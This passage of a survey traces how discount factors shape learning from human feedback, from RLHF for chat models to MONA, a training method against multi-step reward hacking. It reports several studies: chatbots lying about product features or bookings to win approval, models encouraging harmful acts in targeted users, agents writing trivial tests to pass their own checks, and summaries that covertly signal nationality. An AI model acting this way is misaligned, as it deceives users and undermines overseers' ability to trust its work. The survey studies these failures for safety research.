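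The program keeps a real reward function, which no longer contains anyone's judgement about the future, so the agent has to look ahead for itself and needs a higher discount factor. An agent that instead learns the optimal advantage and acts with γ = 0 picks up people's goal but also their mistakes about how to reach it.

People may also judge a clip by what this agent is likely to do next, rather than by what a perfect one would do. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that a good move has a lower value if the agent usually gets the next one wrong. Programs that ignore this can treat a poor agent's clips as examples of the best behaviour. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, likewise assume that people add the reward in a clip to the return they expect from the agent's current policy, which is less demanding than knowing the best policy. MacGlashan and colleagues used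 a similar measure, the advantage over the current policy, for COACH.

If people judge this way, the proof that the discount factor drops out no longer applies. An agent with γ = 0 would choose the action that is best if it then follows its current policy. Choosing this way improves on that policy but may not produce the best one, so the agent needs new comparisons each time its policy changes.

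## 2019 to 2026: language models rewarded one reply at a time

Language models are the best-known systems that learn from people's comparisons, and their training involves two discount factors that are easy to confuse. A model writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers usually set γ = 1 across those tokens. They treat each reply in a conversation as a separate task, which amounts to γ = 0 from one reply to the next.

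### The standard procedure

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the procedure for language models comes from work published in 2019. OpenAI later used it for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and for ChatGPT.

Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. Human raters then compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, much as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of behaviour. Finally, the language model writes replies to prompts from a dataset, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from the version trained on example answers.

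Both discount factors apply in this last step. Within a reply, each token is an action. In InstructGPT, as Knox and colleagues describe it, every token earns a reward of 0 except the last, which earns the score for the whole reply. At γ = 1, every token has the same return. At γ = 0.99, the return of the first token in a 500-token reply would be less than 1% of the score, and at γ = 0 only the last token would get any credit. The high discount factor creates no positive circuits here, because a reply earns one reward however long it is.

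Across turns, however, training works as if γ = 0, even if developers never set that value. Each episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompt may include earlier turns of a conversation, but it comes from a dataset, and the model's reply has no influence on the next prompt. Training therefore doesn't account for whether a reply would have led to a better conversation.

| | Across the tokens of a reply | Across the turns of a conversation |
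|---|---|---|
| One action | One token | One whole reply |
| What happens between actions | Nothing | The user answers |
| Reward | One score, after the last token | One score for each reply |
| Usual γ | 1 | 0, in effect |

Knox and colleagues count only the conversational turns as steps of the real task. Writing token by token is a way of choosing one reply from an enormous number of possible replies, and the user does nothing until the reply is complete.

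### A choice that nobody explained

In 2023, Knox and colleagues criticised ChatGPT, Sparrow and other dialogue systems for treating each reply separately, calling this "an unexplained decision". Reward is normally added up until a task ends. The developers of these systems trained what they called a reward function for conversations with many turns, then used it as if each conversation ended after one reply.

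Each comparison covers a single reply, so the sum of reward in it is the same at every discount factor γ. The program would therefore have learned the same reward function whatever γ the developers had in mind. This means the comparisons can't be used to tell which γ would have been right, although changing γ can change which replies are best.

Knox and colleagues also offer an interpretation in which setting γ = 0 does no harm. If raters judge replies by regret, which takes into account where a reply leads, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage, for which γ = 0 is enough. This interpretation requires no change to the developers' code and would fit the success of the resulting models, which Knox and colleagues call "remarkably effective".

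Two replies to the same prompt start from the same point in the conversation, so a rater who judges by regret only has to know which one leads to a better conversation. That is still hard, because the rater has to guess what the user will write next and how the model will respond. The main evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery-van task, where participants could see the whole map and knew what everything was worth.

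### A question against a guess

Suppose a user makes an unclear request. If the model asks a clarifying question, the rater scores it 0.4 because it doesn't answer anything yet, but the next reply meets the user's needs and scores 0.9. If the model instead guesses what the user meant, the rater scores the guess 0.6 because it looks more helpful, but the guess turns out to be wrong and the next reply scores 0.3.

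| | First reply | Second reply | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 1/3 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The question has the higher return only if γ is above 1/3, so training on one reply at a time (γ = 0) teaches the model to guess. But if the rater looks ahead and scores each first reply by everything it leads to, the question gets 1.3 and the guess 0.9, so the model learns to ask even at γ = 0.

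With such a rater, raising γ can do damage. Suppose one reply solves a problem immediately and is worth 1.0, with nothing more to gain. Another is worth 0.3 now and leads to a second reply worth 0.6, for a total of 0.9. A rater who looks ahead scores the first replies at 1.0 and 0.9, correctly. But a learner that also adds up later scores counts the 0.6 twice, and at γ = 1 it values the slower route at 1.5. It makes this mistake at any γ above 1/6. (Exact advantages would not cause it.)

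### Asking raters to look ahead

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) doubt that raters can be asked to judge a reply by its effect on the whole conversation. They also use the example of a clarifying question, and argue that a rater can hardly tell whether asking was better than answering without seeing how the user responds and what the model does with the response.

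They tested this with simulated lessons. One language model played a teacher who had to explain a topic, and another played a student who liked to learn in a particular way, for instance through discussion or hands-on activities. The teacher did not know the student's preference in advance. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, took the place of the human raters. The researchers trained the teacher in three main ways:

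- The rater compared two possible replies at one point in the lesson, with instructions to judge them by their effect on the overall conversation.
- The program continued the lesson from both replies to the end, and the rater compared the two finished lessons.
- The rater compared two whole lessons, and the learning algorithm worked out which replies had contributed to the result.

The third method did best. Gemini Ultra rated the third method's lessons above the first method's in 82% of comparisons when the teacher was a model with 3 billion parameters, but in only 55% when the teacher had 770 million. Training on single replies was still useful, since the larger teacher's lessons after this training beat those of a teacher trained only on examples in 71% of comparisons.

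Telling this rater to look ahead was therefore not enough, which counts against the harmless reading. But the rater was a language model, and a person with teaching experience might foresee a student's reaction better.

The second method's result is harder to explain, because its rater did see how each reply turned out. A smaller judge still preferred the third method to the second in 59% of comparisons, close to the 60% against the first. Lang and colleagues suggest that the rater's comparisons became outdated. They showed how well a reply worked when the original teacher finished the lesson, but the teacher changed during training. COACH's developers faced the same problem when trainers judged actions against an agent's current behaviour.

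### Adding later turns to the reward

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) still trains on single replies but changes what the reward measures. After each reply, it simulates several ways the conversation might continue, with another language model playing the user. It scores each whole conversation for task success and how engaging it is, then subtracts a penalty for length. The reward for the original reply is the average of these scores.

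The learner can then be as short-sighted as before, because the reward already accounts for later turns. The designer chooses how many further turns to simulate, and this number determines how much of the future counts, as a discount factor otherwise would. With a window of two turns, nothing after those turns affects the reward.

One of their examples closely resembles the choice between the question and the guess. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without saying how it should treat punctuation or capital letters. One reply is a program that makes several wrong assumptions, and the other asks what the user wants. A language model rating the replies' immediate helpfulness preferred the program. A correctness test gave both zero, since the program was wrong and the question contained no code. Once the reward included two or three simulated turns, it clearly favoured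 the question.

Wu and colleagues also compared rewards in a document-writing task. Rewards that included one to three later turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than three kinds of immediate reward. Looking further ahead generally helped, but they recommend two turns because simulation takes a lot of computation.

The trained model asked many more questions, including some unnecessary ones. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. How much asking helps depends on how often users are unclear, and a model trained on tasks where asking usually helps will ask too often elsewhere.

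In one study, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, though some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. The study didn't include a model given the same training with an immediate reward, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead. The evidence for that comes from the document-writing comparison, in which all the users were simulated.

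### Raters who look ahead and get it wrong

A rater who does think about the future may predict it from what the model has just said. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a model can then earn a better score by making the future look better than it will be.

They studied this with a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of the three available models have it. Suppose none of them do. If the chatbot says that one does, the customer buys it and leaves happy. If the customer rates the chatbot at this point, the lie earns a higher score than the truth.

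Liang and colleagues tested two ways of collecting feedback. In one, a simulated customer compared conversations right after making a decision. In the other, the customer first learned the simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement. The chatbot's claims did not affect this outcome, so false claims about it could not improve the chatbot's score. Each method used 10,000 comparisons for training, all made by a language model.

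The measure of true benefit to the customer was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price of the one bought, so the best purchase scored 1. As a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose while this measure fell below zero.

They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after making their decision and again after learning how that decision had turned out.

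| | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, even though what customers got differed greatly. This is a serious problem for the view that γ = 0 is harmless, because that view requires raters to predict consequences correctly, and here they base their predictions on information from the agent itself. Raters who judged each reply only by its tone would have been harder to mislead about the future, but also less useful as teachers.

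The setting favoured this kind of deception because customers could not check anything until after the purchase. The participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read replies the researchers had generated in advance. The result shows how large the effect can be, but it does not establish how common the effect is in ordinary conversations.

Using simulated outcomes leaves the discount factor unchanged. As in CollabLLM, the designers add a reply's future consequences to its reward, but they can include only those that someone can simulate.

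### Approval over a whole conversation

If the learner instead adds up people's approval over many turns, the arithmetic that favours a clarifying question also favours manipulation. Suppose a reply scores 0.4 now and makes the user more dependent on the model, so that the user scores the next reply at 0.9 whatever it contains. An honest reply scores 0.6, and the next one scores 0.3 because the user did not like the advice. These are the same numbers as before, so the manipulative reply has the higher discounted total when γ is above 1/3. The scores alone don't distinguish a learner that has found out what the user needs from one that has changed the user.

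Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight or make another booking, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to return to drugs or violence approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

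In a third setting, which comes closest to the danger of looking ahead, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to earn these higher ratings by leaving out the negative consequences, which made users more likely to try the harmful activity between turns.

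Even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It behaved well with everyone else, so standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the problem. Adding safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings and left it steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

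All these conversations had one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps, expecting more manipulation, but training became unstable and they found no significant increase. They attribute this to their learning method and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as methods improve. Their experiments show that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate people even with a very short horizon, but not that a longer horizon makes this worse, although the third setting shows how it could.

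The researchers also designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the setting with harmful actions unrealistic. It is unknown how many real users would respond in the same way, but the result for the 2% means that even a small number could have an effect.

A low discount factor thus protects only against manipulation that is rewarded in later turns, and some safety researchers cite this protection as one reason for short-sighted training. A low discount factor doesn't protect against a lie that the user rewards immediately, as the booking assistant and the shopping chatbot both show.

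### Agents scored by the final result

Developers now also train language models as agents, which carry out a task over many turns by running programs, searching or operating apps. Rewarding one reply at a time makes little sense here, because a step such as looking up a file or a password achieves nothing by itself. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as giving a single reward at the end, based on whether the agent completed the task. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also gives a single reward at the end, based on an automatic check of the final result.

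Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, distinguish three ways to define an action in such training.

| One action is | Discount factor | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Usually 1 | Episodes run to thousands of steps |
| One reply | Free to choose across turns | Common methods that compare many attempts from the same point become too expensive |
| The whole interaction | Fixed at 1 across turns | Every turn gets the same credit |

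Many developers choose the third. They have the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforce all the turns of the more successful attempts. Formally, the task still has a single action, as it did with one reply, but that action now includes everything the agent does from the first turn to the last. Training gives full weight to everything within the attempt and none to anything after it.

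The second option lets designers test discount factors across turns, and the results so far conflict. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent guessed a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With lower discount factors, the agent needed fewer turns and approached the best strategy, halving the range each time.

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) tested discount factors of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 across turns for agents that use tools to reason, and 0.9 did best. But when Ma and colleagues compared 0.95 with 1, 1 did better. Their agents worked in simulated apps, on tasks such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, the program reran the checks that decide whether the task is complete and rewarded the agent for any increase in the share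 it passed. The agent lost the same amount of reward if it undid that progress, so at γ = 1 it could not gain reward by repeatedly making and undoing progress. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with this method and with an older one, GiGPO, that used the same rewards.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
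|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, and some runs with the same settings differed by several points, so no single gap is certain. But γ = 1 did better in all six comparisons, by very little in one of them.

Ma and colleagues explain the losses as a "length tax". If an agent succeeds after 10 turns, its first turn gets 63% of the final reward at γ = 0.95 (0.95⁹). If it succeeds after 20 turns, the first turn gets 38%. The agent therefore learns to take fewer turns, even when a task needs more. With γ = 0.95, the 9-billion-parameter model's attempts were on average 20% shorter than under a standard method, and the losses occurred mainly on the medium and hard tasks.

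This may also explain why the studies disagree. Discounting helps in the guessing game because the shortest solution is the best. Mathematics problems probably need only a few tool calls, and at γ = 0.9 a reward three turns away keeps 73% of its value. Tasks in the simulated apps can take dozens of operations, and at γ = 0.95 a reward 30 turns away keeps only 21% of its value. None of these studies found a reason to go back to values near zero.

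Agent training has moved far from the one-reply framing, largely by using less human judgement. This doesn't contradict the older pattern of low discount factors for human reward, because the rewards here come mostly from automatic checks, which designers write just as they write the scoring rules of a game. The agent also receives a single reward at the end, so it can't collect more by repeating a loop of actions.

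Where people's preferences still supply the reward, the change has been smaller. In the November 2026 edition, Lambert still presents one prompt and one reply as the standard case, but adds that developers can model a conversation as a longer task. Some researchers model it this way. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), language models learn social skills by talking to each other, and the reward depends on how the conversation ends. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes ITPO, a method that spreads credit for the final outcome over the turns of tutoring sessions and recommendations.

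Even these methods count no reward after the conversation or task ends. A coding agent loses no reward for writing a program that passes every test but that nobody can maintain, and neither does a tutor whose student has forgotten everything a week later.

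## 2014 to 2026: short-sighted training as a safety measure

TAMER's designers chose γ = 0 because it kept learning simple and because they expected the trainer to look ahead. Safety researchers later proposed the same setting for a different reason. An agent that maximises only immediate approval gains nothing from a plan whose benefits come later, so training doesn't push it towards multi-step plans that its overseer fails to understand. The overseer takes the trainer's place and can be a person, a group of people or another program.

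### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, later first author on the 2017 work on comparing clips, proposed an agent without a goal of its own. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This is nearly TAMER's rule, except that TAMER predicts the rating a trainer gives on the spot.

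Christiano's main argument was that mistakes are easier to notice in an approval-directed agent. If a designer gives a capable agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has a reason to hide the error, since people would otherwise correct it. An approval-directed agent whose overseer rates actions carelessly merely behaves carelessly, and the overseer soon notices. The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that look good to its overseer. In chess, for example, it plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hoped to reduce this limitation by making the overseer more capable along with the agent.

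The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer would instead rate a safe crossing at 1, a collapse at −1,000 and waiting at 0, the expected rating for driving is about −9, so the agent waits.

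### MONA and the one-step objective

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. A hack is multi-step if at least two of the agent's actions are necessary and neither is enough by itself.

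Ordinary training maximises the return, which includes later rewards. With MONA, the agent chooses each action to maximise only the sum of two numbers that it receives for that action:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task. No later reward appears in the formula, so γ is 0. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward", in contrast to the "foresight-via-optimization" of ordinary training.

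Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests by how useful they look, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total at γ = 1 | Score that counts for the tests under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

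At any γ above 2/3, ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA teaches it to write thorough tests as long as the overseer finds trivial ones a little less useful, even if the overseer doesn't suspect a trick.

MONA does not prevent tricks that earn reward within a single step. In the second step, for example, the agent could write a program that lists the right output for each test and immediately get the full score. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simplified diagram of the training process, that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by making a bad action sound useful.

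### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in one small grid world. Within each task, both methods used the same scoring and differed only in whether later reward counted towards earlier actions.

The first task was the one in the example. The model practised on 649 programming problems, writing ten tests and then a program for each. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests, and this score counted a tenth as much as the program's score. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, while the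 MONA agents scored higher on better tests that the researchers had held back.

The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a "bad programmer". A more serious doubt is that the result may depend on how the tests were scored. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of the method's developers, why MONA avoids trivial tests, given that they are correct and the scoring instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Lindner thinks the scoring model also slightly favoured thorough tests. The team did not try a score that ignored thoroughness completely. With such a score, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests or trivial ones, and the outcome would depend on what the model tends to write anyway.

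In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA agents scored about that. Ordinary agents scored nearly perfectly because they had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. Changing only the nationality on an application made the ordinary agents' scores drop sharply, but the MONA agents' scores did not.

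The overseer's foresight contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality and got much the same result. Lindner also told Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could copy every relevant fact without being rewarded for it. With long applications and short summaries, a MONA agent would probably need the overseer to reward it for choosing the right facts.

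The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, but the designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode once it detects a box going in. The agent can collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both into the hole. Approval for each action depended on how much reward a separate policy could expect afterwards. That policy pushes in one box and stops, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

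*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the DeepMind team's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of episodes and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. The figures for MONA were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that always blocked the camera when training began, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

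Ordinary training goes wrong easily in all three tasks because Farquhar and colleagues chose them to study this failure. They also built a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could earn more by taking turns to win at low prices. The ordinary agents tried this but never settled on it, so MONA had no cheating to prevent. The experiments therefore show that MONA can remove a multi-step hack where one occurs, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

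### Horizons between one step and the whole task

In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons from one step to the full 50, with the agent counting rewards fully up to the horizon and ignoring any after it. The unwanted behaviour appeared once the horizon was long enough for the agent to connect blocking the camera with the extra reward. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but it still did the task without cheating over a range of horizons, which Lindner loosely put at 5 to 15 steps.

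A cut-off like this differs from a discount factor. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps about 0.1% of its value, so a large enough prize still attracts the agent. With a cut-off before that step, no prize is large enough to count directly. (It can still have an indirect effect, because it changes what the agent will do later within the horizon.)

A longer horizon usually brings more reward, but not always. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the second and gets −91. The first path has the higher return at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so none of them leads to this mistake.

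### The cost in performance

MONA agents almost by definition earn less measured reward, because they don't maximise its sum over time. In the experiments this was an advantage, since the measured reward was wrong. Where the reward is right, a short-sighted agent may miss good plans that make no sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who scored each move in advance probably wouldn't have approved of it.

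The loss is smaller than it would be if the agent imitated an expert. Suppose the approval for each action equals the return an expert could expect after it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest approval then does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it matches or improves on the expert's choice at each step. If the approval comes from the best possible policy, the agent is optimal. These standard results about γ = 0 learning with values that already include the future assume that the overseer's estimates are exact.

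How far an agent can surpass a real overseer is an open question. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks move 37 is a weaker example than it seems, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves that programs discovered look bad until you play about ten more moves, but ten moves is still a small part of a game of about 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgements of a strong amateur to see how much better than the amateur it becomes. Lindner expects a considerable gain, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would not have thought of themselves.

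In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They intended MONA for later systems whose plans people could no longer check. Designers would have to choose how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggests the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic harm. For instance, they might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. By this standard, Lindner says, training language models on single replies is "kind of MONA already".

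### Why approval must not depend on the outcome

An overseer who waits to see how an action turns out before approving it does the looking ahead that the short-sighted objective was supposed to rule out, even though waiting may seem safer. In the example with the tests, the overseer would see that the program passed all the trivial tests and add its score of 1.0 to their 0.6, for a total of 1.6. The thorough tests would get 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. These totals are the same as in ordinary training, so an agent with γ = 0 would now write trivial tests too.

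Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in the loan task. They gave each summary to an unchanging copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the decision's score as the approval. The agent being trained still looked only one step ahead, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries because the copy responded to the tone.

They list six ways of arriving at approval, from the safest to the least safe.

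| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can use only plans the overseer can recognise as good |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that a trick produces it |
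| Finishes the task themselves in a simulation or in reality, and checks the score | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | This is ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second way to be the right choice in many cases. Rohin Shah, a co-author, allows one exception in a reply to readers of their blog post. When an agent operates a computer, he would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple errors.

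This advice conflicts with Liang and colleagues' proposal for their shopping chatbot, which was to collect feedback after customers had learned the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work but prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with single-step deception by other means. The better approach probably depends on whether the agent can influence how people measure the outcome. The chatbot's claims could not change whether a television had the right screen, but an agent that writes its own tests decides what counts as success.

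### A reproduction with learned approval

In the grid world, the approval came from a policy that already knew the right behaviour. Real overseers don't have such a policy, so Heath tested approval learned from examples. One model predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it belonged to the cheating behaviour. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

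In Heath's best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original trained for about a million. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can hardly do the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might have produced a capable agent or brought the cheating back. Heath also ran most settings only once.

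The learned approval also relied on examples that someone had already identified as cheating. MONA is supposed to work when the overseer can't recognise cheating, so even a successful run would not have tested that case. Heath reran an exact version of the original grid-world method, but took the comparison of 91.5% with 0% from the released data instead of repeating the training.

### Objections and replies

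Richard Ngo raised several objections to short-sighted training in 2020, before MONA existed. The most practical is that such training moves the work of looking ahead from the agent to the overseer. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the answer before giving a reward, and the learning algorithm will assign some of the credit to the email. The overseer of a short-sighted agent has to judge the email before anyone has answered it. Similarly, a programmer training an ordinary agent to play Go only has to recognise a win, while the overseer of a short-sighted agent has to understand the merits of every move.

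Rohin Shah replied that someone has to predict an action's distant effects in any case, since nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback. Shah would leave the prediction to overseers, with help from AI, because an agent may not share people's idea of a good result. This argument is strong for effects that take decades but weaker for the email, where the answer may arrive in an hour.

Ngo also showed that γ = 0 is not safe in itself. For any approval M, a designer can construct a reward that makes a far-sighted agent behave in the same way:

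R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

In the test-writing example with γ = 1, writing thorough tests would earn 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and writing trivial ones would earn 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Adding the program's score brings the totals back to the overseer's approval scores of 0.8 and 0.6. So the protection has to come from what the overseer approves of, and an overseer who approves of harmful plans will get them at any γ. An agent with γ = 0 may still think far ahead, because that can help it predict what its overseer will approve of.

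Shah agreed with both points but thought human mistakes would affect far-sighted and short-sighted agents differently. Suppose a faulty reward of 100 is ten steps away. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 90 at the start, so a far-sighted agent seeks it out. A short-sighted agent gets it only if it arrives there for other reasons. Mistaken approval would produce a long harmful plan only if the overseer approved of every step in it.

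Ngo thought this could happen through the overseer's imagination. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the planned book contains persuasive propaganda, imagining the book may make the overseer like it and so approve the first paragraph. Ngo argued that an overseer who can't foresee the book in enough detail to be persuaded can't foresee enough to train a capable agent.

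When Filan raised this with Lindner, he agreed that an agent which already planned this way could win approval. But he said training would produce such an agent only by accident, because the early steps of a trick usually look odd and get less reward than honest ones. Filan said the danger arises when an overseer foresees that a plan will score well but not that it will do so by bad means. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the preparations, and one who foresees both will disapprove. Lindner thought such partial foresight was unlikely in a person who considers a plan carefully, and more likely in a prediction market where people bet only on the score.

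No experiment has settled this disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the grid world, and Lindner considers such errors fairly harmless because they rarely favour the first step of a trick. An overseer with a consistent bias could favour it every time. An agent may also have goals that its training did not reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might commit its future self to a long plan, even though MONA gives it no incentive to do so.

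### The same demand on the teacher

TAMER and MONA both need a teacher whose immediate feedback accounts for an action's later consequences. Live trainers often give such feedback without being told to, since many of them use feedback to judge the action. MONA's designers have to arrange for it by choosing what the overseer knows and asking the overseer to estimate how useful the action will be in the future.

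A gap in the teacher's knowledge limits what the agent learns under both methods, but under MONA it also protects the overseer. If a trainer doesn't recognise a shortcut through the maze, a TAMER robot never learns it. A MONA agent would miss the shortcut too, but the same gap keeps the overseer from rewarding the first step of a trick they don't understand. The overseer can't have this protection without also losing good plans, because they can't tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one when they understand neither.

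A teacher who is wrong about the future is a bigger problem than one who can't see it, because an agent with γ = 0 can still lie to win immediate approval, as the shopping chatbot did.

MONA also needs overseers to apply a more stable standard than live trainers seem to use. If an overseer judges actions against the agent's earlier behaviour, as the virtual dog's trainers did, approval for a useful action may fade once the agent has adopted it. The grid-world experiments avoided this problem because a fixed policy gave the approval.
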